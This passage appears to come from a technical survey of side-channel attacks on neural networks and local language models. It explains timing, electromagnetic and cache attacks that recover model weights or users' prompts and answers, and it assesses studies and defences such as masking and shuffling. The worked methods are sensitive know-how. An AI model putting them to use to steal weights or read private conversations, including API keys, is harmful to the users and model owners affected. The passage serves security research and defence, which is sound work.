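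These values are exact for all practical purposes, but to get them the attacker must know the architecture, see the outputs and time each layer precisely, either by monitoring the cache or by taking a power trace. The attacker must also be able to send inputs as small as 10⁻³⁶, which a service that accepts pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255 wouldn't allow. The analysis also assumes that the software processes neurons one after another. Optimised libraries handle many multiplications at once, which would probably make the steps harder to distinguish. *Subnormal Number Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Berrios, 2024) later used subnormal timing in a software-only attack, but on networks whose weights can take only two values.

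Most processors can be set to replace subnormals with zero, which removes the slow cases. Gongye and colleagues warn that this may reduce accuracy, but they did not measure by how much. The loss is likely to be small for networks like theirs, because all the models they trained or found online had weights and biases between −0.02 and 0.02. Multiplying ordinary inputs by weights of that size rarely gives a result near 10⁻³⁸. The setting doesn't make floating-point arithmetic fully constant-time, though. *Data-Dependent Instruction Timing Channels* (Jhala, Lerner and Shacham, 2019) reports timing differences even for numbers that are not subnormal. Andrysco and colleagues went further and wrote a constant-time library that avoids floating-point numbers.

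### Zeros in Intel's matrix unit

Lee and colleagues explain that accelerators usually do arithmetic in a fixed number of cycles, so an observer can time a whole layer but not a single multiplication. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix-multiplication unit in recent server processors that had seemed to run in fixed time, ran faster when more of its operands were zero. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles with no zeros, 45,953 when half the values were zero, and 38,747 when all were. *THOR* also confirmed that AMX had no subnormal leak.

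The researchers suspect that AMX somehow skips zeros, although they inferred this from timing, not the circuit's design. Intel confirmed the findings. The timing difference persisted when the researchers fixed the processor's clock frequency, so the frequency changes described earlier don't explain it.

The THOR attacker is an ordinary program on the same server, possibly on another core. It sends inputs to the network and times the responses, without needing to see the answers. It sends the inputs in pairs, each made up of a random mix of zeros and non-zero numbers and a second input with the zeros and non-zeros swapped. If the weights are (0.3, 0, 0.7, 0), the input (5, 0, 5, 0) takes longer than (0, 5, 0, 5) because AMX has two non-zero products to compute instead of none. If the gap is large enough, the attacker keeps the slower input and records which of its positions were non-zero.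 Over many pairs, positions with a non-zero weight are non-zero in more than half of the kept inputs, while positions with a zero weight are non-zero in about half.

Dizani and colleagues tested this on a single-layer network with 64 hidden weights. They had correctly classified 60% of the weights as zero or non-zero after 5 minutes, and all of them after 50 minutes. The attack does not recover the values of the non-zero weights or the ratios between them. It also reveals little unless many weights are exactly zero, as in a pruned network. At the measured rate of 76.8 weights an hour, mapping the zeros in a large convolutional layer with 2,359,296 weights would take about three and a half years, even if the method worked equally well at that size.

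The signal also depends on how recently AMX was used. Dizani and colleagues could measure it clearly only when the unit had been idle for a while, which they call a cold state. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025), a study of how AMX powers down when idle, places the leak in the unit's lowest power state. An attacker would therefore have much less to measure on a server that uses AMX continuously.

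This dependence suggests keeping AMX warm at all times as a defence. Dizani and colleagues found that doing so increased power consumption by between 2.59% and 12.33%. A warm unit multiplies at its fastest, but the extra power could push the processor to its limit sooner and force AMX to slow down. Random delays or limits on the number of queries would also hinder the attack, but they would slow service for everyone. Rounding or hiding the network's answers would not help, because the attacker never looks at them. Running the network in an enclave would not help either, because AMX's timing depends on zeros in the same way there.

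## Weight values recovered from electromagnetic emissions

Zeros and subnormals reveal weights only on hardware that treats them specially, but the power use and electromagnetic emissions of an ordinary multiplication also depend on the numbers being multiplied. One multiplication contributes very little to the field around a chip. But an attacker who records the same computation thousands or millions of times, with different inputs, can use statistics to separate the multiplication's effect from the chip's other activity.

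### Testing guesses against measurements

In correlation power analysis, an attacker predicts how much power a computation would use for each guess of a secret, then keeps the guess whose predictions best match the measurements. The method works just as well with the electromagnetic field, which a small probe can measure over one part of a chip. The attacker needs to know the inputs, the architecture and the order in which the software does its arithmetic.

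A neuron adds up its products a few at a time, so a register (a storage slot inside the processor) holds a series of partial sums:

*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ.

If the attacker knows the previous sum and the input, the weight *w*ⱼ is the only unknown. A common model assumes that overwriting a register uses power in proportion to the number of bits that change, called the Hamming distance between the old and new values. If the old value was zero, the Hamming distance is the number of ones in the new value, called its Hamming weight.

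Suppose that an eight-bit register holds a partial sum of 9, or 00001001 in binary. The next weight is 5, but the attacker knows only that it is 3, 5 or 7. For an input of 1, a weight of 5 would change the sum to 14, or 00001110, which differs from the old value in three bits. A weight of 3 would change it to 12, or 00001100, which differs in two. The attacker predicts the number of changed bits for other inputs in the same way and measures the electromagnetic field when the register changes.

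| Input *x* | Measured field | Bit changes if *w* = 3 | Bit changes if *w* = 5 | Bit changes if *w* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 18.1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Correlation with the field | | −0.71 | 0.98 | −0.35 |

The last row gives Pearson's correlation coefficient,

*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*t* − *t̄*) / √(Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²),

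where *h* is the predicted number of bit changes, *t* is the measurement, and a bar marks an average. It equals 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion. The attacker therefore chooses 5, adds its contribution to the partial sum and moves on to the next weight. With only five measurements, a wrong candidate could easily have scored well by chance. More traces make such accidents rarer and average out the noise from the rest of the chip.

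The method is efficient because it recovers one weight at a time. A filter of nine 8-bit weights has 256⁹ (about 4.7 × 10²¹) possible settings, but an attacker who works through its partial sums in order needs only 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses.

### From microcontrollers to GPUs

Batina and colleagues demonstrated this kind of weight recovery in 2018 on two microcontrollers, the small processors found in sensors and appliances. They opened the package of an 8-bit chip, held a probe over it and fed the network known random inputs. A microcontroller performs one operation at a time, so each multiplication occupies its own part of the recorded signal, or trace. A 32-bit floating-point weight has too many possible values to test them all, so the researchers considered only values between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. They used 1,000 traces for each test.

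In one test, the method returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89. An error that small hardly affects a neural network, whereas one wrong bit makes a cryptographic key useless. The second chip, a 32-bit ARM processor running at 84 megahertz, gave a noisier signal and needed twice as many measurements.

The traces also revealed the architecture. Multiplications look different from the activation functions that follow them, such as ReLU, so the researchers could count the neurons by eye. They could identify each activation function by its duration. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds and the smoother sigmoid function took about 189. To find where one layer ended, they tested whether a neuron's multiplications correlated better with the network's inputs or with the outputs of neurons they had already recovered. One network they reconstructed this way had three hidden layers, with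 6, 5 and 5 neurons.

GPUs are much harder targets, because they run many threads (parallel strands of a program) at once and their timing varies from run to run. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers that run neural networks in products such as cameras and drones. The attacker needs physical access to the device, knowledge of the network's architecture and an identical board to practise on. The researchers removed the heatsink and placed the probe beside capacitors near the chip. They disassembled the code that NVIDIA's software generates to learn the order of the partial sums. On the practice board, they compared traces in which one weight stayed fixed with traces in which it varied, which showed when that weight leaked.

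The researchers tested the attack on EfficientNet-B0, a real image-classifier design, with random weights. On the Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers from two layers. Collecting the traces took ten days, and aligning them took one or two more. On the newer Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters stored as 8-bit integers (INT8), all from the first layer. Collection and alignment took a day each.

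The 8-bit attack stopped at the first layer because a single GPU instruction multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds all the products to the total. An attacker must therefore guess four weights together, with 2³² possibilities. The first layer of this network avoided the problem because the images had only one channel, so each partial sum depended on a single weight. For layers with more inputs, the attacker can isolate a weight by setting three of the four inputs to zero, which worked in a separate test on a fully connected layer. Deeper in a network, the attacker would have to find images that produce zeros in the right places. Horvath and colleagues describe a possible method for this but did not show that it works.

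### Predicting the work of a whole group of threads

The first attack on GPUs targeted their general-purpose cores, but large networks mostly run on Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extracted weights from Tensor Cores for the first time, again on a Jetson Orin Nano.

NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. *BarraCUDA* had predicted the bit changes from one thread and treated the others as noise. On the Tensor Cores, however, a warp multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs at the same time, and the attacker knows all 16. The warp-level method therefore adds up the predictions for all the affected registers:

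*P* = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆,

where HDᵢ is the predicted Hamming distance for the *i*th result. In an ideal case, where the 16 results vary independently and contribute equally to the field, this sum correlates four times as strongly with the measurement as any one of them. The number of traces needed falls with the square of the correlation, so the attacker would need about a sixteenth as many.

The second method, which the researchers call higher-order, relies on the way a filter reuses the same weights as it slides across an image. The attacker takes measurements *t*ₓ and *t*ᵧ from two moments when the same weight is in use, combines them as (*t*ₓ + *t*ᵧ)², and compares the result with the sum of the two warp-level predictions. The researchers chose the square because it worked best in their experiments. In one example that combined three moments, the true weight ranked first among the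 candidates after just over 10,000 traces.

The target was a small image network with two layers, each containing 32 3 × 3 filters. The researchers recovered all 288 weights (32 × 9) in the first layer. Each result combined four weights, so they chose inputs that removed the effect of three. Even then, the first weight in each filter can be difficult to recover because the running sum is zero before its product is added. Doubling a binary number only shifts its digits to the left, so candidate weights of 3 and 6 predict the same number of bit changes for every positive input. Horvath and colleagues suggest working with the first two weights together instead.

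| Attack | Hardware | Weights recovered | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | 8-bit microcontroller | individual weights in small networks | 1,000 per test |
| *BarraCUDA*, 16-bit | Jetson Nano, 920 MHz | 9,564 parameters, two layers | up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA*, 8-bit | Jetson Orin Nano, 625 MHz | 316 parameters, one layer | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| *Kraken*, close range | Jetson Orin Nano, 920 MHz, Tensor Cores | 288 weights, one layer | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |

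*Kraken* reports two averages for its warp-level method, 300,000 and 100,000 traces, and contrasts them with the "millions" that the earlier attack required. This overstates the improvement in trace count, since the earlier attack also needed only 300,000 on average for 8-bit weights. However, the newer hardware was harder to attack because it had a faster clock and did more work in parallel. The most convincing evidence of progress is that the attack works on Tensor Cores at all, and that combining several moments can reduce the number of traces further.

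### How long a whole model would take

Once the traces are ready, *BarraCUDA* takes about five minutes to find an 8-bit weight. At that rate, working through a language model with 7 billion weights one after another would take

7,000,000,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 66,500 years.

An attacker may not need to recover every weight. Many developers start from a public model and customise it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a pair of narrow matrices, for some of the large matrices. A large matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter pair eight numbers wide has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536. A model with 32 layers and two such pairs per layer therefore has about 4.2 million private weights. Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker who already has the public model needs only these. At five minutes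 each, recovering 4 million of them would still take about 38 years. The saving depends on the developer keeping the adapter separate, since merging it into the large matrices changes all of their weights.

These figures measure computing time, not time spent next to the victim's device. One set of traces can serve for many weights, and an attacker can analyse different neurons on different computers. With a thousand computers working at the same rate, the adapter would take two weeks and the full model 66 years. With 100,000, the full model would take eight months. Better software might also shorten the analysis. The 16-bit attack took only six minutes to test about 35,000 candidates per weight, while the 8-bit attack took five minutes with only 256, so most of those five minutes was probably spent on something other than comparing candidates.

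However, the attacker can't do all of the work in parallel. Each partial sum depends on the weights before it, so recovering the weights of a neuron with 4,096 inputs would take about two weeks if the hardware adds its products in a single sequence. The attacker also has to finish one layer before calculating the inputs to the next.

More seriously, the five-minute rate applies only when one weight is unknown at a time. In deeper 8-bit layers, the attacker faces 2³² candidates for each group of four weights, about 17 million times as many as for one weight. Horvath and colleagues judged that extracting their entire image classifier, which has millions of parameters, was beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. With a language model, the attacker also cannot set selected input numbers to zero, because users can choose only which tokens to send,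 and each token's row in the embedding table is fixed.

### Measurements from a distance

The extractions above needed a probe within millimetres of an exposed chip or its power supply. *Kraken* also includes an exploratory test with an antenna, aimed at Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, running on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card with its heatsink in place. The antenna was 25 centimetres away, and then 1 metre away behind glass. *Kraken* calls this a far-field attack, but in physics the far field can begin close to the source. A standard formula puts its start at 2*D*²/*λ*, where *D* is the width of the source and *λ* the wavelength. For a chip 2.5 centimetres wide and a wavelength of 12 centimetres, that is about 1 centimetre.

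The GPU's clock emits a radio signal whose strength changes slightly with the data being processed. The researchers tuned a radio receiver to the clock frequency, 2,565 megahertz, and looked for signs of individual weights. In this model, each result that reaches a register combines eight weights. They assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven and tried to identify the eighth among 5,106 candidates. With 2 million traces recorded from 1 metre away and averaged to reduce noise, the true weight ranked first, fifth and twelfth in tests on three matrices.

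The signal therefore carries information about weights at that distance, but the test falls far short of extracting them. Without the assumption about the other seven weights, the attacker would also have to guess their combined contribution. Horvath and colleagues estimate that this would mean up to 2⁴⁴ possibilities per weight, even if the contribution stayed the same in every trace. The embedding table makes it hard to keep the contribution constant, and they describe the attack as not yet practical.

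Other facts are much easier to recover than individual weights. Each generated token produced a distinct burst in the recorded signal, so an observer could count the tokens in an answer. Architecture is also easier to recover, because whole operations last longer and leave stronger patterns than a single weight does. The researchers found that emissions at the GPU's memory frequency were much stronger than those at its core clock, but judged the core clock more likely to carry the fine detail needed for weights. An earlier attack, *Clairvoyance* (2022), used far-field emissions to learn the architecture of image networks, and *ModelSpy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, also targets architecture at a distance.

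### Recovering words instead of weights

When the weights are public, the same kind of measurement can reveal a user's inputs to the model. Batina and colleagues had already shown this on their microcontroller, where they could reliably recover an input from about 20 multiplications. The first layer multiplies each input by many different known weights, so a single trace contains many measurements that depend on the same unknown input.

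The October 2026 study *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* applied this idea to text. Its target was a version of Llama 3.2 1B running on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, with a probe held against the underside of the board. The attack looks at the last step in producing each token. By then, the model has summarised the text so far in a list of 2,048 numbers called the hidden state, *h*. It multiplies this list by a public matrix *W*, with one row for each token in its vocabulary, to get scores for all 128,256 possible next tokens:

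*z* = *Wh*.

The emissions from this multiplication depend on the numbers in *h*.

The researchers recorded 120,750 traces while the model produced 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". They converted each trace into an image of its frequencies over time and trained an image classifier to recognise the word. The classifier identified the correct word in 97.2% of the test traces, while classifiers that worked directly on the waveform were right only 5% to 7% of the time. Training on 250 traces per word gave 89.0% accuracy, so an attacker with less time on the practice device could still identify most words.

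A classifier trained on 50 words can output only those words, so the second attack estimates the hidden state and multiplies it by *W* to score the whole vocabulary. For words in the training set, it ranked the right token first in 94.3% of traces. For 25 words outside the training set, the best version ranked the right token in the top 100 in 67.0% of traces, with a median rank of 54, but never in the top five. These results fall far short of recovering arbitrary text, but the guesses can reveal the subject. In an earlier version, for example, the guesses for "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient".

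The study's third attack used the estimated hidden state to reconstruct the user's prompt. The researchers trained a separate language model on 2.68 million pairs of prompts and hidden states, all generated in software with the public model. The reconstruction contained the exact secret word in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. But every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by that word, and the researchers measured the model as it produced the word. The result therefore mostly confirms that they could recover a word in the answer. It doesn't show that the attack could recover a long prompt whose details never appear in the reply.

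The laboratory conditions also made the attack easier. The researchers fixed the processor's frequency, used an electrical signal to mark the start of the multiplication, and took their training and test traces from the same collection. They acknowledge that an attacker would have to cope with changing frequencies and differences between recording sessions. To address this, they propose collecting more varied training data and aligning traces automatically.

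### Masking, shuffling and a defence that failed

Horvath and colleagues expect a metal enclosure to stop their far-field attack, but shielding does little against someone who can open the device. When told of the findings in *BarraCUDA*, NVIDIA acknowledged them and advised users to prevent physical access. That advice is hard to follow for a street camera or a drone sold to a customer, so designers may also need to change the computation itself to make its emissions reveal less about the weights.

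Shuffling performs independent multiplications in a new random order each time the network runs. The sum is the same in any order, but the attacker no longer knows which weight is in use at a given moment. With nine multiplications, a particular weight is in the expected position in only one run out of nine. Its correlation with the trace falls to about a ninth, so the attacker needs roughly 81 times as many traces. Attackers can partly offset this by adding together the measurements from all nine positions.

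Masking splits a secret into random parts. In eight-bit arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 256, software can replace a weight *w* with two parts, *w* − *r* and *r*, using a new random *r* for every run. If *w* = 5 and *r* = 200, the parts are 61 and 200. For an input of 3, the software calculates 61 × 3 = 183 and 200 × 3 = 600, which wraps around to 88. Adding the results gives 271, which wraps around to 15, the same as 5 × 3. Because each part is random, predictions based on a weight of 5 no longer correlate with the emissions from either multiplication. An attacker can still combine measurements of both parts, much as the higher-order method combines several moments, but usually needs many more traces.

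Masking in two parts at least doubles the multiplications, and functions such as ReLU need extra care because they depend on the complete sum. Both defences need a steady supply of unpredictable random numbers, and Batina and colleagues say generating these takes a lot of chip area and reduces speed. They expected masking to slow a network substantially but did not measure the slowdown. *BarraCUDA* suggests making 16-bit networks harder to attack, with less overhead, by starting each sum with the neuron's bias instead of zero. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, from up to 2³² combinations.

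These overheads explain the appeal of MACPruning, the defence that randomly skips less important multiplications in the first layer. Skipping is meant to save work, and it also disrupts correlation power analysis. It moves later multiplications to different places in the trace and prevents the attacker from knowing which products went into a partial sum.

*Double Strike* (January 2026) exploited the code that decides which multiplications to skip. If an input is important, the code always performs the multiplication. Otherwise, it uses a random bit to decide. The three outcomes take different paths through the program and leave patterns of different lengths in the power trace. The researchers used pattern matching to label every step, cut out the important multiplications and joined them together in order. They could then apply ordinary correlation power analysis as if the defence were absent.

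The test used a Cortex-M4 microcontroller running at 7.37 megahertz and a network whose first layer had five neurons. With 50,000 traces, standard analysis recovered 3 of the 25 important weights targeted, so the defence worked against an attacker who ignored the patterns. After the extra processing, the analysis recovered 24. It also recovered all 10 of the less important weights, because the processor continued to leak a weight while handling the next one.

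The experiment has two limitations. The original code for MACPruning wasn't public, so the researchers wrote their own version from its description. They also assumed, when attacking each weight, that the attacker had already recovered the earlier ones correctly. But their argument against the design doesn't depend on these details. They say that removing the branches would not be enough, because performing a multiplication and skipping it are still different operations. An observer who can tell the two apart over many runs can identify the important weights, because the program never skips them.

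## Prompts and answers read from token table lookups

Language model software looks up every token in a table, and the memory address it reads depends on the token. It reads the numbers that represent each input token from the embedding table and the text of each output token from a second table. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 show that an ordinary program on the same computer can observe these lookups through the processor's cache and recover much of a conversation. The studies mainly target models that people run on their own machines, often to avoid sending private text to a company.

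### Identifying a token from one cache line

Suppose a model represents each token by 4,096 numbers of two bytes each. One row of its embedding table then takes up 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or 128 cache lines. The rows are in order of token number, so the row for token 1,000 starts 8,192,000 bytes into the table. If an observer finds that the line at byte 8,196,096 has just entered the cache, then

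⌊8,196,096 / 8,192⌋ = 1,000,

and the software has just read the row for token 1,000. Because the rows are so long, different tokens never share a line, and seeing any one of the 128 lines is enough. Most developers publish their vocabularies, so the observer can look up which word or fragment has that number.

The table lookups expose answers as well as prompts. A language model produces each new token from the text so far, so the software feeds every output token back in and looks up its row too.

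The two 2025 studies observed these rows with Flush+Reload, which requires the spy program and the victim to share the memory that holds the table. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that programs such as llama.cpp, which many people use to run models at home, load faster by asking the operating system to map the model file instead of copying it into private memory. All programs that map the file share one copy in memory, so a spy program with permission to read the file can map it too. If the victim doesn't map its file, the spy can try to exploit page deduplication, a feature that merges identical blocks of memory belonging to different programs.

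Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, also monitored the model file, but were less certain why the attack worked. Their victim ran the model on a GPU, whose memory the spy could not observe. They suspected that unified memory, an NVIDIA feature that keeps data consistent between the processor and the GPU, made the lookups visible. Gao and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that most local software leaves the embedding lookup on the processor even when a GPU does the rest. Both groups attacked llama.cpp, so this probably explains both results.

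Gao and colleagues tested the attack on ten programs at their default settings, with 20 samples each. The attack worked on all ten when the model ran on the CPU, and on nine when it ran on a GPU. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which looked up the table rows on the GPU.

### Watching a few hundred tokens

Adiletta and Sunar's spy program repeatedly checked one cache line for each token on a list. The victim keeps reading other parts of the model, which soon push a token's row out of the cache, so a spy with a long list misses most of the evidence before it gets back to each line. This happened with a thousand tokens, while a list of five was short enough to check in time but revealed very little. A list of about 200 worked best. In a test with a small model, every 100 microseconds spent processing a hit lost about 5% of the tokens.

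For English text, the researchers built their token lists from the most common words in film dialogue. They put questions from Quora to Llama 3.1 8B and recovered up to 40% of the tokens in a single answer, with the best results from lists of 150 to 250 tokens. This figure probably overstates how much an attacker would learn, because the most common tokens are words such as "the", "and" and "to". Such a short list would omit most of the names, diagnoses and amounts of money that make a conversation private.

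The method is better suited to API keys, the secret strings that give a program access to an online service. People sometimes paste a key into a prompt when they ask a model to write code, and the model repeats it in the answer. The test keys were random identifiers with 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), which the model's software splits into short fragments. There are far fewer such fragments than English words. Adiletta and Sunar calculated from 100,000 random keys that the 250 most frequent fragments would cover 86.3% of a key on average, but a complete key only 1.4% of the time. Covering a complete key 83.4% of the time would take 1,250 fragments, which is too many to watch at once.

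The spy therefore watches a different set of fragments each time the key reappears, for example when the user asks for a change to the code.

| Tokens watched at once | Interactions to recover 50% of the key | Interactions to recover 80% | Interactions to recover all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7 | 66 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 33 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 400 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Seeing the key once typically revealed 80% to 90% of it. If 6 of the 32 hexadecimal digits were missing and the attacker knew their positions, about 16.8 million (16⁶) possibilities would remain. A computer can easily check that many, but the attacker would have to try them on the online service, which could block repeated failures. Recovering the whole key through the cache took at least nine interactions, and few users would repeat a key that often.

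### Recovering order and removing noise

Gao and colleagues monitored the entire vocabulary with a spy that divided the table among 15 continuously running threads. For a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, each thread still had to check more than 2,000 rows, about ten times as many as Adiletta and Sunar found workable, so differences in hardware or software probably helped as well. Gao and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the spy never contacts the model, but a user who checked the processor's activity might notice 15 busy threads.

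Recent Intel processors made monitoring harder because they scan memory for values that look like addresses and fetch the data at those addresses in advance. The spy's list of addresses triggered this feature, which loaded almost every row the spy was trying to observe and produced about 5.6 million false hits a second. The researchers fixed this by storing the list in a form the processor did not recognise as addresses.

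The attacker must also work out the order of the tokens. During prefill, the software looks up the prompt's tokens in a batch, so the hits arrive close together and in a scrambled order. During decode, it looks up one output token at a time, with a gap while the model calculates the next. The attacker can therefore use the change in spacing to find where the answer begins, then read the answer's tokens in order.

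The regular rhythm of the answer also helps to remove errors. In one test, the model produced a token about every 10 milliseconds. An invented trace at that speed might look like this:

| Time | Token observed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The | normal |
| 10 ms | patient | normal |
| 20 ms | has | normal |
| 24 ms | violin | too early, so probably a false hit |
| 30 ms | type | normal |
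| 50 ms | diabetes | 20 ms after the last token, so the spy probably missed one |

The timing shows that a token is missing between "type" and "diabetes" but not which one, and both "1" and "2" would fit. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to make these corrections. They gave each token in ordinary text an artificial time, deleted some tokens at random and inserted others, and trained the model to restore the original. This let them prepare the attack without any measurements from the victim.

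A second language model puts the prompt's tokens back in order, using the recovered answer as a guide. It needs a guide because even 20 different tokens can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ (20!) ways. If the answer is about treating a dog's cough, for instance, the prompt probably was too.

### How accurately the text came back

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on five models and five sets of prompts, with the victim running llama.cpp. They measured character similarity, which is 100% minus the share of characters that need changing to correct the recovered text. It averaged 94.8% for answers and 82.7% for prompts. The attack was much less accurate on long prompts, scoring 32% to 34% on a set whose prompts averaged around 200 tokens.

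For answers, most of this accuracy came directly from the cache. Removing the language model that corrects errors lowered the average by only about 10 percentage points. The attack could also recover unusual strings absent from its training data, such as the name "freddy krueger".

The researchers also reported success rates of 99.1% for answers and 99.9% for prompts, counting a reconstruction as successful if its meaning was close enough to the original's. To measure closeness, they used a model to convert each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They set the threshold at 0.77 after asking 100 people whether reconstructed sentences captured the private content of the originals.

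This success rate is a poor measure of how well the attack recovers prompts. In one test, Gao and colleagues reconstructed prompts from the answers alone and succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 99.7% when they also used the prompts' lookups. Adding the lookups raised character similarity from 55.2% to 76.2%. A prompt's subject is usually obvious from the answer, so the prompt's lookups are most useful for recovering the exact words.

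### Turning tokens back into text

The third attack targets the table used to convert output tokens into text (detokenization). This table normally stays in the processor's memory even when the whole model is on a GPU. The victim does not share the table with other processes, so Weiss and colleagues could not use Flush+Reload on it. They used Prime+Probe instead, which reveals only the cache set that each entry uses.

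They monitored the innermost cache, which on their processors has 64 sets. If each table entry takes up *E* bytes and the table starts at the beginning of a page, the entry for token *r* falls into set

⌊*rE*/64⌋ mod 64.

Suppose that each entry is 32 bytes long. Token 1,000 is then in set 500 mod 64 = 52. Token 1,001 shares its cache line and is in the same set. Tokens 1,128 and 1,129 are also in set 52, and so are two of every 128 tokens after that. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so each set corresponds to

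128,256 / 64 = 2,004 tokens.

Identifying one token out of 128,256 takes about 17 bits of information, and knowing the set provides only 6. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, or about 500 per set. The measurements are also noisy. When the researchers trained a classifier to identify tokens directly from individual traces, it was right less than 1% of the time.

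They dealt with the noise and the ambiguity in three steps:

1. Find the right moment. The spy uses Flush+Reload on the library's shared conversion code to learn when a conversion starts, and measures the cache sets only during the next few microseconds. In a test with 1.2 million conversions, it detected 97.66% of them and raised no false alarms.
2. Group similar tokens. Each measurement is a list of 64 times, one per cache set. A small neural network learns to give similar outputs for repeated measurements of the same token, and a clustering method sorts the tokens into 64 groups. The spy can then replace every measurement with the number of its group. About 75% of new measurements went into the correct group.
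3. Translate the groups into text. The researchers trained Flan-T5-XL, a language model, to turn a series of group numbers into the original words. One version reconstructs the first 32 tokens of an answer. A second continues 32 tokens at a time, using the previous stretch of reconstructed text as context.

The last step works because very few combinations of words make sense. In this invented example, each group contains only three words.

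| Position | Words in the observed group |
|---|---|
| 1 | reduce, planet, Tuesday |
| 2 | your, seven, beneath |
| 3 | salt, sugar, carpet |
| 4 | intake, violin, purple |

There are 81 possible sequences, but only "reduce your salt intake" and "reduce your sugar intake" make sense. The trace doesn't distinguish between them, so the language model picks whichever is more common in its training data. With 2,004 tokens per group, a stretch of 32 tokens has more than 10¹⁰⁵ possible sequences. Grammar and context rule out nearly all of them, but several sensible ones may remain.

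### Success rates by model and type of text

Weiss and colleagues tested general conversations (UltraChat), medical answers (ChatDoctor) and computer code (Code-Alpaca), using a laptop, a desktop and two software libraries. The ranges below cover all four combinations of machine and library.

| Text | Model | Success, first 32 tokens | Success, whole answer | First 32 tokens exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
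| General | Phi-3-mini | 55–62% | 84–87% | 13–18% |
| General | Llama 3 | 26–45% | 57–75% | 3–8% |
| Medical | Phi-3-mini | 64–85% | 90–93% | 0.3–36% |
| Medical | Llama 3 | 34–52% | 60–81% | 3–6% |
| Code | Phi-3-mini | 85–90% | 88–96% | not reported |
| Code | Llama 3 | 50–82% | 49–87% | not reported |

Text from Llama 3 was harder to recover, as expected with a vocabulary four times as large. Medical answers and code generally gave higher success rates because their wording is more predictable. Standard phrases may explain some of this success. For example, the medical answer printed in the paper opens with a greeting and a sentence of reassurance. The reconstruction repeats both word for word, but they look like a stock opening and reveal nothing about the patient.

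The attack usually succeeded more often on whole answers than on openings, but exact recovery was more common for openings. It recovered fewer than 1% of whole answers to general or medical questions word for word.

These tests used existing text rather than live conversations. The researchers measured each token 50 times by running the conversion routine repeatedly, then matched the measurements to the text. They used 30 of the measurements for training and 20 for testing. For a more realistic test, they attacked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that manages files and personal tasks, while it ran Phi-3-mini. Success on the first 32 tokens fell to 30.12%, from 61.55% in the matching laboratory test. Weiss and colleagues attribute the drop to irregular timing and imperfect alignment of the measurements. In a separate experiment, randomly corrupting 15% of the group numbers reduced success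 by a similar amount, from 57.51% to about 30%.

Newer hardware also weakened the attack. On a 13th-generation Intel laptop processor, it succeeded on the openings of 38.40% of general answers from Phi-3-mini and 31.97% from Llama 3. Such processors fetch more data in advance, which disturbs the cache. They also combine two kinds of core, only one of which supports SMT, so the spy learns nothing while the victim runs on a core without SMT.

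### Why a plausible reconstruction can be wrong

*Detokenization Leaks* used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether each reconstruction succeeded. Weiss and colleagues describe the standard as semantic equivalence, or the same function for code, but their instructions to the model were much looser. For general conversations, it was to accept a reconstruction that captured the same topic, intent, structure, style or key points, "even if partial or noisy". For code, the same general topic or structure was enough. The medical instructions were stricter and required the same specific symptoms, conditions or treatments.

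Several reconstructions that passed would seriously mislead an attacker. One answer began by comparing fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome, but its reconstruction began with a sentence about cyanobacteria and fungi. In others, "weight loss strategies" became "weight loss surgery", Yale's medical school became Ohio State's, and a program that encrypted a message became one that calculated a hash, a kind of fingerprint that nobody can decrypt.

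However, the judge did not accept every fluent sentence. When the researchers put all tokens into a single group, so that the trace carried no information about the words, the success rate for the openings of general answers fell almost to zero. The cache measurements therefore reveal something about the text, but the success rate makes the leak look larger than it is.

These errors are hard to spot because the language model writes equally fluent text whether or not it has good evidence for a word. An attacker who read "weight loss surgery" would have no obvious reason to doubt it. The method is also likely to do worst on rare names and numbers, because it chooses common wording when the evidence is ambiguous. The embedding-table attacks are more reliable for these because they observe the rare token's own row.

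### What each attack requires

| | Adiletta and Sunar | Gao and colleagues | Weiss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | embedding table | embedding table | token-to-text table |
| Text recovered | parts of the answer | prompt and answer | answer |
| Memory shared with the victim | model data | model data | library code |
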